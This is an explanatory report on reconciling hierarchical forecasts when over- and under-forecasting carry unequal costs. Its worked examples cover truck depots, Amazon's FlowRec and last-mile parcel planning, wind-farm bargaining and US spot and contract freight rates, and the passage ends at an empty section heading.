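For percentage error, the best forecast of the total is almost twice the sum of the best forecasts for the parts when the series are uncorrelated. The commentary says that such forecasts are never coherent, which is slightly too strong. If the two series were always equal, the best forecast of the total would be twice the best forecast of either one, so the forecasts would add up, but few depots are that alike.

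Kolassa was responding to *On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts* (Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes, 2023), a guide for researchers and practitioners. He agrees with most of it but objects to its recommendation of absolute-error measures for coherent forecasts. He accepts these measures if demand is symmetric, but points out that daily sales of one product in one shop are not. He advises scoring coherent point forecasts by squared error and putting more work into forecasting the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of demands at the depots.

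Researchers have responded only in part to Kolassa's argument. *Forecast reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2024), a review that Kourentzes also co-wrote, still calls coherence a "desirable condition" for forecasts. According to Hu and Kang, the review also discusses why quantiles do not add up. Hu and Kang accept Kolassa's argument and ask which output has to add up. If a planner simulates a thousand days from a joint distribution, the four depots' trucks add up to the firm's total on every simulated day. The 0.75-quantiles from those days do not add up and need no correction.

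The case for coherent point forecasts is strongest when people use the numbers together, as in a budget, and those numbers should be means. The case is weak when each level feeds a separate decision. Kolassa gives the example of a retailer that restocks shops from daily forecasts by shop and regional warehouses from weekly forecasts by region. Such decisions use quantiles, and Hu and Kang show that unless all the series rise and fall together, any set of quantiles that adds up at every level must be wrong for at least one series at some level. If the truck firm's head office wants depot bookings that add up to 113.5 and the trucks can't move, the extra cost is 6%, or about 310 a day.

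## How can forecasts at different levels be made to agree when errors have unequal costs?

A firm may need forecasts that add up even if the cheapest bookings do not, either for a budget or because its planning system rejects a regional total that differs from the sum of its depots. Researchers designed the standard reconciliation methods for mean forecasts, so a firm with unequal costs has to adapt them or decide which of its numbers need to agree.

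### The standard methods

Suppose again that a planner forecasts a mean of 100 trucks for one depot, 60 for another and 150 for the region, which contains only those two depots. Bottom-up reconciliation keeps the depot forecasts and raises the regional forecast to 160. Top-down reconciliation keeps the regional forecast of 150 and divides it in the ratio of the depot forecasts, into 93.75 and 56.25. In a deeper hierarchy, a planner can also start from a middle level, adding its forecasts to get the higher levels and dividing them to get the lower ones. All three methods discard some of the forecasts.

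Minimum-trace reconciliation, or MinT, uses all of them. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Through Trace Minimization*, looked for the linear rule that gives the smallest total error variance while keeping unbiased forecasts unbiased. The answer is

$$\tilde y = S\,(S^\top W^{-1}S)^{-1}S^\top W^{-1}\,\hat y,$$

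where $\hat y$ lists the base forecasts, $\tilde y$ lists the reconciled ones, $S$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that builds every series from the depots, and $W$ is the covariance matrix of the base forecasts' errors.

When there is one total and the errors are uncorrelated, the formula divides the gap among the series in proportion to their error variances. If the first depot's forecast has an error variance of 300 and the other two forecasts have 100 each, the 10-truck gap is closed by lowering the first depot's forecast by 6 trucks, lowering the second's by 2 and raising the region's by 2. The reconciled forecasts are 94, 58 and 152. Each is also more accurate because it now uses information from the others. The first depot's error variance falls from 300 to 120, and the other two fall from 100 to 80.

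$W$ is unknown and must be estimated. For the 85 tourism series that Hu and Kang used, it has 3,655 distinct entries, and their first forecast had only 52 quarters of data to estimate them from. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation* (2025) proposes choosing the forecasts that do best under the worst covariance matrix in a plausible range. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (2026) replaces squared adjustments with a loss that is less sensitive to irregular series. Both methods protect the firm from bad inputs, but neither addresses unequal costs.

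MinT assumes that base forecasts are unbiased, but a 0.75-quantile forecast is deliberately biased upward. If a planner enters quantiles into the MinT formula, it treats part of the safety margin as forecast error.

### Reconcile the distribution, then read off the quantile

A firm can reconcile the whole predictive distribution before choosing quantiles. It simulates, say, a thousand sets of base values for the two depots and the region, and applies the MinT formula to each set. The depot values then add up to the regional value in every simulated case, and the firm can read a quantile from each series. Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation*, set out a general framework for reconciling distributions. Gamakumara, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilisitic forecasts in hierarchical time series*, proved that a linear rule can recover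 the true distribution if that distribution is elliptical, as the normal is.

The table compares the two orders of work for the two depots, with normal errors and a critical ratio of 0.75.

| Series | Base mean | Reconciled mean | Reconcile, then take the 0.75-quantile | Take 0.75-quantiles, then reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First depot | 100 | 94 | 101.4 | 98.7 |
| Second depot | 60 | 58 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
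| Region | 150 | 152 | 158.0 | 161.1 |

The last column is the only quantile column that adds up, but all three of its bookings are wrong. The depots book too little and the region too much, which raises the expected cost of errors by 2% to 5%, depending on the series. The column before it gives the right bookings, which are 101.4 and 64.0 for depots that keep their own trucks and 158.0 for a regional office that can send trucks to either depot. The firm uses the figure for the level that buys.

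This works only if the simulated cases have the right correlations. Hu and Kang describe a method by Ben Taieb and colleagues that simulates each series separately and then arranges the values to match the correlation pattern in past data. Sorting each depot's simulated values and adding the lowest to the lowest, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on would also make the quantiles add up, but only by assuming that all the depots are busy on the same days. For the four independent depots in the earlier example, it would give a firm-wide booking of 127 trucks instead of 113.5.

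Relations other than sums cause further problems. A transport budget is the number of trucks multiplied by the price per truck, so its mean generally differs from the mean number of trucks multiplied by the mean price. Hu and Kang also show that reconciling a distribution to such a relation can have several answers. In their example, forecasts of price and volume are independent and skewed, and their product must equal a known revenue of 100. One analyst keeps the simulated cases in which revenue is very close to 100. Another keeps those in which the price is very close to 100 divided by the volume. The two conditions look equivalent, but the mean volume is 26.9 for the first analyst and 48.5 for the second, however small the tolerance. A firm that reconciles budgets this way has to specify which quantity it measures and with what tolerance.

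### Choose the rule by pinball loss

MinT minimises error variance, but a buyer with unequal costs wants to minimise expected pinball loss. Ho-Nguyen, Alipour and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation for Quantiles*, choose the reconciliation rule that minimises this loss at a given quantile level. They approximate the expected loss with samples from the base forecasts, so demand can have any distribution. They also replace the sharp corner in the pinball loss with a smooth curve, so that a computer can improve the rule step by step. They prove that the result approaches the true minimum as both approximations improve, and report statistically significant gains in accuracy over MinT on simulated and real data.

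The gains probably depend on how far the data depart from MinT's assumptions. For normal demand, the lowest possible cost of errors is proportional to their standard deviation. If the covariance matrix is right, MinT gives every series the smallest standard deviation that an unbiased linear rule can achieve, and so the lowest pinball loss at every level. A rule trained on pinball loss can do better only if demand is not normal, the covariance estimates are poor or the base forecasts are biased. All three are common, especially at a small depot with many days of little or no demand.

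This method ties the rule to one quantile level, so the firm has to find a new rule if the haulier stops giving refunds and the critical ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.375. The quantiles of the reconciled distribution also won't add up, because the method improves their accuracy without forcing them to agree.

### Penalise disagreement during training

Han, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2021), in *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series*, reconcile forecasts while training the models. They first train the models for the lowest level with ordinary pinball loss. At each higher level, they add a weighted penalty for any difference between the median forecast and the sum of the medians below it. For example, if the loss is squared error and the penalty's weight is 1, a fitted value lies halfway between the data and the sum of the forecasts below.

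Penalising other quantiles for not adding up would push them towards wrong values. Han and colleagues instead compare squared distances from the median, and penalise

$$\left[(Q_0^\tau-Q_0^{0.5})^2-\sum_i (Q_i^\tau-Q_i^{0.5})^2\right]^2,$$

where $Q_0^\tau$ is the total's quantile at level $\tau$ and $Q_i^\tau$ is part $i$'s. This leaves out a small correction for disagreement between the central forecasts. The penalty is zero for independent normal demands. Each of the four depots, for example, has a margin of 6.74 trucks, and four times 6.74 squared equals the firm's margin of 13.5 squared.

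It is not zero when demands are correlated. If every pair of depots has a correlation of 0.5, the firm should book 121.3 trucks, but the penalty pulls the forecast towards 113.5. A firm whose depots all get busy before Christmas would then have too few trucks when it most needs them.

Han and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including the 42,840 series of Walmart sales from the M5 forecasting competition. Their score was proportional to the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. With one of their neural networks, the method scored 0.069 at the top level, against 0.096 for the best version of MinT and 0.146 without reconciliation. At the lowest level it scored 0.164, the same as without reconciliation, because those models use no information from the levels above. With a simple autoregressive model, it did worse than no reconciliation at the third of four levels, 0.279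 against 0.265. The method might therefore help a head office that buys for everyone a good deal, but it would not help a depot that buys for itself. The forecasts agree only approximately, so a system that needs exact totals still needs a final adjustment.

### Amazon's network version

Forecasts for a delivery network may have to agree in ways that a tree of regions and depots cannot represent. Suppose depot A sends some trucks through a hub and others directly to customers, while depot B sends all its trucks through the hub. A truck from A that passes through the hub counts toward both A's total and the hub's, but neither total includes all the trucks in the other.

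Sharma and colleagues at Amazon built FlowRec for such networks. It treats trucks as a flow and requires the forecast for each site and each road to equal the sum of the forecasts for the routes that use it. Among the flows that satisfy this, it picks the one closest to the base forecasts.

Suppose the planner forecasts 40 trucks from A through the hub, 20 from A directly and 30 from B through the hub. Separate models forecast 68 for depot A and 70 for the hub. The hub's forecast agrees with its routes, but A's is 8 trucks higher than the 60 on its routes. To keep the example short, leave out the forecasts for individual roads. Minimising the sum of the squared adjustments then gives these results:

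| Series | Base forecast | Reconciled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A through the hub | 40 | 42 |
| A direct | 20 | 23 |
| B through the hub | 30 | 29 |
| Depot A in total | 68 | 65 |
| Hub in total | 70 | 71 |

One disagreement at depot A has changed every number, including the forecast for depot B's trucks.

FlowRec saves time by not estimating a covariance matrix. On networks with few roads per site, its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of sites, compared with the cube for MinT. In tests on 100 random networks of up to 50 sites, it ran 3 to 40 times as fast as MinT, and its errors could be less than a fifth of those of the base forecasts. On Australian tourism data, it matched MinT's accuracy, ran 18 times as fast and used a seventh of the memory.

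FlowRec's speed is an advantage for a company with a large network, but the accuracy results have two limitations. FlowRec gives every series equal weight, and the researchers also ran MinT with equal weights instead of an estimated covariance matrix, so the tests do not measure how much accuracy a firm would lose by ignoring which forecasts are reliable. The base forecasts for the random networks were the true values plus random noise, which is probably easier to remove than real forecast errors because real errors are often in the same direction.

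One of the paper's results on updating also seems to be wrong for squared error. Under that result, the old reconciliation remains the best if a single base forecast moves closer to its reconciled value. With equal weights, the forecasts of 100, 60 and 150 become 96.7, 56.7 and 153.3. If the region's forecast then rises to 152, the gap shrinks to 8 trucks, and the best answer changes to 97.3, 57.3 and 154.7. The result does hold for absolute error if the new forecast lies between the old one and the reconciled value. A firm that uses squared error should rerun the reconciliation after each update, which takes little computation with FlowRec.

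### Different prices for raising and cutting

Sharma and colleagues prove that a computer can solve the problem quickly for a broad class of losses. The loss for each series must be a smooth, strictly convex function of the size of the adjustment, so raising a forecast by ten trucks adds the same loss as cutting it by ten. They also want to handle asymmetric losses, because firms pay a premium for last-minute purchases, but they leave that to future work.

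The computing is not the obstacle. For absolute error, FlowRec already solves a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software handles at very large scale. It uses one variable for the size of each adjustment. To allow unequal prices, use two, $u_i$ for the amount by which series $i$ rises and $v_i$ for the amount by which it falls:

$$\min \sum_i (r_i u_i + s_i v_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde y_i-\hat y_i = u_i - v_i,\quad u_i,\,v_i\ge 0,$$

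together with the constraints that make the forecasts add up. Here $r_i$ is the price of raising the forecast by one truck and $s_i$ the price of cutting it. The objective is still linear, so this is still a linear programme. Squaring $u_i$ and $v_i$ gives an asymmetric squared loss, which ordinary convex optimisation can handle.

The difficulty is that the loss measures changes to the forecasts rather than their errors. Suppose the planner sets a penalty of 300 per truck for cutting a forecast, because a cut may leave the firm short, and 100 per truck for raising one. To reconcile depot forecasts of 100 and 60 trucks with a regional forecast of 150, the programme can cut the depots by a total of 10 trucks, for a penalty of 3,000, or raise the region by 10, for a penalty of 1,000. It therefore raises the region to 160. With these penalties at every level, the programme always chooses the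 higher total.

Now suppose the regional forecast is very good, regional demand is normal with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 5, and trucks can move between the two depots.

| Regional booking | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|
| 150, the original forecast | 800 |
| 153.4, the 0.75-quantile | 640 |
| 160, after the cheapest adjustment | 1,020 |

The adjustment that looked cheapest makes the booking worse than leaving it alone, because the programme counts trucks moved away from a forecast, while the firm pays for the gap between trucks booked and trucks needed.

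If the three base forecasts are means and already agree, the programme leaves them unchanged, so it adds no safety margin even though a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus. If the planner enters 0.75-quantiles instead, the programme treats the saving from pooling as a disagreement between the forecasts. For the four depots, it would raise the firm's booking from 113.5 trucks to 127, which costs more if trucks can move between depots.

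Pricing adjustments does make sense when the starting numbers are commitments. If the depots have already booked trucks, adding one the day before costs 560 and cancelling one recovers 400, whatever the original forecast was. A network programme with those prices could find the cheapest revision to the plan, but it would still need a separate charge for shortages and surpluses on the day. Sharma and colleagues list the revision of committed resources as another open problem.

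### Measure the cost against demand

Replacing the base forecasts in the programme with simulated demand fixes this. For each simulated day and each series, $u_i$ becomes the shortfall and $v_i$ the surplus, and the programme finds the coherent forecasts with the lowest average cost. It remains linear, but it now has a pair of variables for every series on every simulated day.

Suppose each of the four depots books its own trucks, which cannot move between depots, while head office hires the drivers from an agency that can send them anywhere. As with trucks, a missing driver costs an extra 300 and a spare one costs 100. Planning separately, the depots would book 127 trucks in total and head office would hire 113.5 drivers. If the two totals must match, the best plan is 29.6 trucks per depot and 118.5 drivers. Each depot then has enough trucks on 68% of days, and the firm has enough drivers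 on 82%. These two probabilities average 75%, the critical ratio.

| Plan | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|
| 127 trucks and 113.5 drivers | 7,630 |
| 118.5 of each | 7,820 |
| 113.5 of each | 7,930 |
| 127 of each | 8,110 |

Making the totals match costs at least 190 a day, or 2.5%. If they have to match only because of a spreadsheet, the firm would do better to change the spreadsheet.

The same approach works for LINEX loss, under which the cost of a shortage grows exponentially. If every pair of depots has a correlation of 0.5 and $a$ is 0.05 per truck, the best forecasts are 27.5 trucks for each depot, or 110 in total, but 125 for the firm. The coherent forecasts with the lowest total expected loss are 30.6 for each depot and 122.3 for the firm. Ordinary least squares splits the 15-truck gap equally among the five forecasts and gives nearly the same result, 30.5 and 122, because LINEX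 loss is almost quadratic near its minimum. In this example, reconciling the right LINEX forecasts with ordinary least squares therefore adds very little expected loss.

For either loss, the method needs a predictive distribution and a cost for every level where resources are bought. Levels where people only read the forecasts should have no weight in the calculation.

### When the depots belong to different firms

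Minimising the total cost can make one participant worse off, which matters if that participant can withdraw. Wen and Pinson study this for wind farms with different owners that sell through one portfolio manager. Each farm forecasts its own output, the manager forecasts the total, and the group must agree on one offer to the market.

Under the two-price system for imbalances, adding up the farms' own offers never raises their combined imbalance cost, whatever the wind conditions, because one farm's surplus can offset another's shortfall. The group may be able to do better by changing the forecasts, but then it has to decide how much weight to give each participant's costs. Wen and Pinson use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the participants' gains over trading alone and rules out any agreement that leaves a participant worse off on average.

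The bargaining solution can choose a different plan from minimising the total. Suppose two depots can choose between two plans. The first saves one depot 900 and the other 100, and the second saves them 500 and 400. The first has the larger total saving, 1,000 against 900, but the bargaining solution selects the second because the product of its savings is larger, 200,000 against 90,000.

In the wind farm model, a neural network uses the separate forecasts and recent market data to produce farm forecasts that sum to the group total. The manager trades the total and uses the farm forecasts to divide the imbalance cost. Each farm pays a weighted average of the cost it would have faced trading its own forecast alone and a share of the group's actual cost proportional to the energy it produced. The manager keeps whatever remains after covering the group's cost.

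Wen and Pinson first simulated four farms with fixed prices that made the 0.75-quantile the best offer. When the farms submitted quantile forecasts, reconciling them to minimise squared error mostly left the farms with less profit than trading alone. Training a network on bargaining over profits usually did better than adding up the farms' offers, but its forecasts had a higher root mean squared error, mostly 0.67 to 0.70 MW, compared with about 0.60 MW for the network trained on squared error.

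They then used two years of hourly Danish prices. The table shows average profits in euros per hour.

| Method | Farm 1 | Farm 2 | Farm 3 | Farm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each farm trades alone | 15.69 | 28.05 | 33.54 | 23.35 |
| Add up the farms' forecasts | 15.81 | 28.25 | 33.71 | 23.43 |
| Reconcile to minimise squared error | 15.83 | 28.27 | 33.71 | 23.45 |
| Reconcile by bargaining | 15.92 | 28.45 | 33.95 | 23.62 |

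Bargaining raised each farm's profit by 1.2% to 1.5% over trading alone. Just under half of the combined gain came from pooling, which requires no new forecasting method. The comparison also favours bargaining, because the farms trading alone offered their mean forecasts instead of the best quantile for the prices. The wind data were American, so the test leaves out any link between the farms' output and Danish prices. That link can matter a great deal when everyone is short at once.

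The agreement may not be stable, either. Wen and Pinson assume that the farms all cooperate or all trade alone, but under their sharing rule a few farms might earn more by forming a smaller group. New members could also reduce the profits of existing ones. Hauliers sharing trucks would face the same difficulties.

### When the total is fixed

Sometimes the total is a limit on what the firm can buy. In the earlier stock-sharing example from Hu and Kang, two shops share 85 units. Mean demand is 40 at the first shop and 60 at the second, with standard deviations of 20 and 10. A missing unit costs 9 at the first shop and 1.5 at the second, and a spare unit costs 1 at either. Without a limit, the shops would order about 67 and 62 units.

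Six reasonable-sounding methods produce six splits that all add up to 85.

| Method | First shop | Second shop | Expected cost | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected demand at each shop if total demand were exactly 85 | 27.5 | 57.5 | 147.0 | 61% |
| Smallest change to the distribution that makes mean total demand 85 | 28.7 | 56.3 | 140.6 | 54% |
| Cut both mean forecasts equally | 32.5 | 52.5 | 123.2 | 35% |
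| Cut the mean forecasts in proportion to their variances, as MinT does | 28.0 | 57.0 | 144.3 | 58% |
| Minimise expected cost | 51.1 | 33.9 | 91.1 | 0% |
| Split equally | 42.5 | 42.5 | 96.9 | 6% |

The mean forecasts add up to 100, so MinT has to remove 15 units. It takes 12 of them from the first shop because that shop's forecast is less certain. This makes sense for estimating demand, but running out is also more expensive at that shop. Although MinT is the more refined statistical method, it does worse here than cutting both forecasts equally, and both methods do much worse than ignoring the forecasts and splitting the stock in half.

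As with booking one more truck, a planner finds the cheapest split by looking at the value of one more unit, and moves units between the shops until that value is equal in both. With 51.1 units, the first shop has a 25% chance of running out, so one more unit would save 9 with probability 25% and cost 1 with probability 75%, an expected net saving of about 1.50. The second shop, with 33.9 units, runs out almost every time, and one more unit there would also save 1.50.

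The right answer depends on where the 85 came from. If customers had already placed 85 orders in total, but the firm did not yet know at which shops, the first row would be the correct mean forecast for each shop. The costs in the table would no longer apply, because they assume that total demand is still uncertain. If 85 is all the stock the supplier can deliver, it gives no information about demand, and adjusting the forecasts to match it only hides the shortage.

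With the cheapest split, the second shop would also disappoint customers almost every day. If the shops have separate owners, the second owner might reasonably refuse, and an equal split that costs 6% more could be the better agreement.

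## What happens when delivery and freight planners forecast this way?

The truck firm can read its two unit costs off a contract, but a parcel company has to work them out from payroll, carrier invoices and cancelled routes, and they differ between buildings. Casadei and colleagues describe a way to do this for Amazon's European "last mile", the final leg from a local delivery station to the customer's door. Their method adjusts Amazon's week-ahead parcel forecast for each station.

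### What one parcel too many or too few costs

In the study, a "heavy" week has more parcels than forecast and a "light" week has fewer. The study includes these costs for each.

| Source of cost | How the study measures it |
|---|---|
| **Heavy week (under-forecast)** | |
| Overtime in the station | extra hours times the overtime rate |
| Third-party carriers | their price minus Amazon's own cost, for parcels Amazon lacks the capacity to deliver |
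| Thinner routes | deliveries per paid hour lost when Amazon caps its own volume |
| Late parcels | late items times an estimate of the future revenue each one loses |
| **Light week (over-forecast)** | |
| Cancelled routes | payments to delivery firms for routes promised and withdrawn |
| Too many routes | spare driver hours times their hourly cost |
| Idle station staff | spare hours times their hourly cost, if volume is more than 5% below forecast |

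Payroll and invoices supply some of these figures, but the cost of a late parcel is an estimate, and it can change the best forecast considerably. Suppose over-forecasting by one parcel costs 1.00, and under-forecasting by one costs 1.00 in overtime and carriers plus 0.50 in lost business. The critical ratio is then 0.60. If the lost business is worth 1.50 instead, the ratio rises to 0.71.

For each station, the method calculates the underage cost, $c_u$, by dividing the total cost of all heavy weeks by the number of parcels above forecast in those weeks. It calculates the overage cost, $c_o$, from light weeks in the same way. Recent weeks count for more, with the newest tenth of the records weighted ten times as heavily as the oldest tenth. In a 2024 backtest, these averages predicted later costs per parcel with 84% accuracy.

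### Removing the effect of the day-ahead forecast

Amazon also forecasts each station's volume one day ahead, and stations change their staffing in response, so a week's recorded cost reflects both forecasts. Casadei and colleagues try to isolate the cost of the week-ahead error.

Suppose the week-ahead forecast was 10,000 parcels, the day-ahead forecast raised it to 10,400, and 11,000 arrived. Demand was 10% above the first forecast, and the revision covered 4 of those 10 points. The method assumes the week would have cost 4% more without the revision, so a recorded cost of 6,000 becomes 6,240. If the day-ahead forecast had instead moved the wrong way, to 9,700, the method would reduce the cost by 3%, to 5,820. It caps each correction at 5%, because a station has little time to change its capacity overnight.

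This correction looks too small. If every unplanned parcel costs the same, the recorded 6,000 paid for the 600 parcels above the day-ahead forecast, or 10 each. Without the revision, 1,000 parcels would have been unplanned, and they would have cost 10,000.

Whether to remove the effect at all is also debatable. When the truck firm could buy again a day ahead, the cost of booking one truck too few a week ahead fell from 300 to 60. A station will also still get a day-ahead forecast, so the true cost of a week-ahead error is the cost of correcting it overnight plus the cost of whatever the correction misses. Neither problem necessarily does much harm, because only the ratio of the two costs affects the forecast and both may be off by a similar proportion. Dropping the step reduced the estimated annual savings only from $5.1 million to $4.9 million.

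### The critical ratio under another name

The method then shifts the forecast until the chances of a surplus and a shortage are inversely proportional to their costs:

$$\frac{P(D\le Q)}{P(D>Q)} = \frac{c_u}{c_o}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(D\le Q)=\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of parcels that arrive and $Q$ is the shifted forecast, so the rule is the newsvendor formula. Casadei and colleagues assume normal errors centred on the original forecast, which makes the shift $z^*\sigma$, as for the truck firm. If over-forecasting by one parcel costs twice as much as under-forecasting by one, the ratio is one third. A station with a forecast of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 800 should plan for about 9,655. In 2023, Calzoni and colleagues proposed choosing the cheapest quantile for a whole country. The newer method does this for each station, using observed costs.

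After each week, the method calculates how much the shift saved. Suppose it added 500 parcels to a forecast of 10,000, demand was 10,300, and each parcel costs 3 if under-forecast and 1 if over-forecast. The first 300 added parcels saved 900 and the other 200 cost 200, for a net saving of 700.

If savings persistently differ from the model's predictions, planners can make two corrections. The first adds the original forecast's average error to the shift, so a station that has received 100 parcels more than forecast on average plans for 100 more. The second adds the average error in past unit cost predictions to next week's predicted costs. Both need a record of the forecast before the shift, which is another reason to store the forecast and the booking separately. Neither corrects for skewed errors or for unit costs that rise with the size of the error.

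### A fifth of the cost of errors

Casadei and colleagues estimate that perfect week-ahead forecasts would have saved Amazon's European last mile $25.7 million in 2024. In a backtest on that year's data, their method would have saved $5.1 million, or 19.8% of that amount. Even without the day-ahead correction or the extra weight on recent weeks, it would have saved $4.7 million, so most of the gain came from the basic shift. They planned a pilot in Italy for January 2025 but report no results.

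Amazon's 19.8% saving is plausible. For normal errors, moving from the mean to the best quantile saves a fraction $1-e^{-z^{*2}/2}$ of the cost of errors, which is about a fifth at the truck firm's three-to-one cost ratio. Theory therefore predicts Amazon's saving if one error, in either direction, typically costs about three times as much as the other. On average, 39.7% of each shift turned out to be useful, close to the 37% that theory predicts for the same ratio.

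However, the backtest values every parcel of the shift at a constant unit cost, so it shares that assumption with the method it is testing. It also assumes that stations would have followed the new forecast and that their costs would not have changed as a result.

### Stations that should plan low

In Mallorca in high season, hotels and restaurants compete for the same workers, and the high wages favour planning low, as they do at the German stations near the Swiss border. The reason isn't obvious, because high wages raise the cost of overtime as well as idle time.

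This is probably because some shortage costs don't depend on local wages. Suppose overtime pays 50% extra, and each hour short also costs 8 in third-party carriers and late parcels. At a wage of 20, an hour short costs 18 and an idle hour costs 20, so the critical ratio is 0.47. At a wage of 30, the costs are 23 and 30, and the ratio falls to 0.43.

Casadei and colleagues note that staff who like their workplace are more willing to work overtime, which makes shortages cheaper. They are also more willing to take voluntary time off when there is little to do, which makes surpluses cheaper. Surplus staff inside the station, unlike surplus drivers and routes, cost nothing if volume is no more than 5% below forecast, because enough people choose to go home.

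A free band like this breaks the assumption of constant unit costs. Suppose a station expects 10,000 parcels with a standard deviation of 800. Each parcel beyond the plan costs 1, and each surplus parcel costs nothing up to 500 and 1 after that. The cheapest plan is 10,250 parcels, where a shortage is as likely as a surplus of more than 500. A method that averages the surplus cost over all light weeks would put it at 0.41 per parcel, calculate a critical ratio of 0.71, and plan for 10,446.

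| Planned parcels | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000, the original forecast | 449 |
| 10,250, the cheapest plan | 419 |
| 10,446, from the average unit cost | 437 |

The averaging method gets less than half of the available saving. The distortion at a real station would be smaller, because the free band covers only part of the cost. Casadei and colleagues infer from their 84% accuracy that unit costs are roughly constant, but the average cost can be stable from month to month even if the first surplus parcel is free and the thousandth is expensive.

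The assumption of normally distributed errors is weakest in the busiest weeks. *Robust Dynamic Staffing with Predictions* (2025), which models the same staffing problem, mentions shocks from unexpected traffic on Amazon's website that standard machine-learning forecasts can't capture accurately. It evaluates staffing plans by their worst-case cost instead of their average cost, so it does not depend on a particular error distribution. Most of its results also hold when unit costs rise with the error. However, planning for the worst case usually costs more in ordinary weeks, and a company with hundreds of stations can absorb the cost of an occasional bad week at one of them.

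The method also treats each station separately. If two neighbouring stations can lend each other drivers, their separate safety margins add up to more than the pair needs, as the depots' margins did. If most stations in a region planned low in the same week, they would all call on the same third-party carriers, which might then charge more and so change the costs that justified planning low.

### One schedule for many weeks

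A freight carrier designs a schedule and repeats it for a whole season, so one demand figure for each flow of goods has to represent many different weeks. *Periodic Freight Demand Estimation for Large-scale Tactical Planning* (2021) compared several such figures by the cost of the resulting plan. With both forecasting models, the maximum, rather than the mean, gave the cheapest plan.

Plans based on these forecasts could cost less than plans based on the mean of actual past demand, even though the forecasts had fairly large errors. Choosing the right statistic could therefore matter more than having perfect data. The models predicted peaks poorly, and using the maximum probably made up for some of that. The comparison was calculated from past data rather than tested on a working network.

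### Truck freight: when the last-minute price is the lower one

The truck firm always pays more at the last minute, but American shippers often do not. They move most loads at contract rates, which they negotiate in advance with carriers and brokers. According to DAT's *Dry van report*, about 15% of loads moved on the spot market in late 2023. DAT runs a freight marketplace and collects invoices from shippers, brokers and carriers. A contract usually fixes the price but does not force a carrier to accept every load. When the contract carriers refuse, the shipper pays the spot price.

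In June 2026, the spot rate for dry vans, the standard enclosed trailers, rose above the contract rate for the first time since February 2022 (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026). In October 2025, the contract rate had averaged $2.42 a mile and the spot rate $2.07 (DAT, 2025). By July 2026, both averaged $3.01 (DAT, 2026).

The table shows how these changes affect the critical ratio. It assumes that a truck booked on contract but not used costs the shipper $0.30 a mile in charges or lost goodwill. DAT's spot rate is what a broker pays the carrier. Shippers pay more, so the last two columns add an assumed 15% broker markup.

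| Month | Contract rate | Spot rate | $c_u$ at published rates | $c_u$ with broker's margin | Critical ratio with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 3.06 | 2.43 | −0.63 | −0.27 | none |
| October 2023 | 2.57 | 2.09 | −0.48 | −0.17 | none |
| October 2025 | 2.42 | 2.07 | −0.35 | −0.04 | none |
| June 2026 | 2.89 | 3.00 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| July 2026 | 3.01 | 3.01 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

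When spot is cheaper than contract, every contract truck loses money whether or not the shipper needs it, so on price alone the shipper should book none and buy everything on the spot market. The formula doesn't work in this case because $c_u$ is negative. At the published rates for October 2025, for example, it gives a "probability" of 7.

In June 2026, the best booking depends heavily on the broker's margin. At the published rates the ratio is 0.27, so a depot with a mean demand of 100 trucks and a standard deviation of 20 should book 88. With the 15% margin, it should book 108. The two published averages are prices paid by different people, so a shipper who compared them could easily book too few trucks.

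Shippers still signed contracts when spot was cheaper because they also wanted reliability. Chris Caplice, DAT's chief scientist, said in 2025 that the shippers DAT polled were putting reliable capacity ahead of small savings. At the published October 2025 rates, a contract truck cost $175 more than a spot truck on a 500-mile haul. Including the assumed broker's margin, the difference was about $20, a modest price for not having to search for a truck on the day.

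### Prices that move faster than contracts

Demand had little to do with the change in 2026. In June, DAT's index of van loads was almost the same as a year before, but rates excluding fuel were at least 39% higher for all three main trailer types. DAT attributed much of the increase to a shortage of qualified drivers after regulatory changes and immigration enforcement. A shipper whose demand forecast was accurate and unchanged would still have needed to change its bookings.

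Contract prices follow spot prices with a delay. U.S. Bank (2026), which publishes freight rates with DAT, found that average van spot rates excluding fuel rose 31% in the year to May 2026, while contract rates rose 9%. A shipper that had fixed a price of $2.42 a mile in October 2025 would have paid $0.58 a mile less than the spot rate by June. The contract was then most valuable to the shipper, but its carriers also had the most to gain by refusing loads.

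Refusals can greatly change the best booking. In the earlier case, the last-minute price is equally likely to be 600 or 1,000, and the truck firm should book 113.5 trucks. If hauliers refuse 30% of the booked trucks on the expensive days and return the money, the best booking rises to 150, although mean demand is only 100. Booking 150 trucks then costs about 4,500 a day more than perfect foresight would, compared with 6,600 for booking 113.5.

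On cheap days the firm would then cancel about 50 trucks. Carriers would soon stop believing its bookings, as the chip manufacturer's supplier did, and might refuse even more of them. The shipper would probably do better to pay more for a contract that carriers have a reason to honour.

Spot prices are fairly predictable over a few weeks. In August 2026, DAT's *Dry van spot rates* gave its 35-day forecast a margin of about 7 cents either way, on a rate of $2.19 excluding fuel. The forecast rate was 54 cents higher than the actual rate had been a year earlier. A firm booking trucks for next week can therefore use a recent spot price, but one signing a contract for the year faces far more uncertainty about $c_u$.

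National averages also hide the higher prices on days when many shippers are short of trucks at once. The average van spot rate was $3.05 in October 2026, according to Guthrie (2026) in *DAT*, and reached $3.18 in Thanksgiving week. Guthrie reports that the 10-cent rise that week was the largest for Thanksgiving week since at least 2016. A shipper that runs short in the same weeks as everyone else should use the prices from those weeks.

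### Evidence from warehouses and shops

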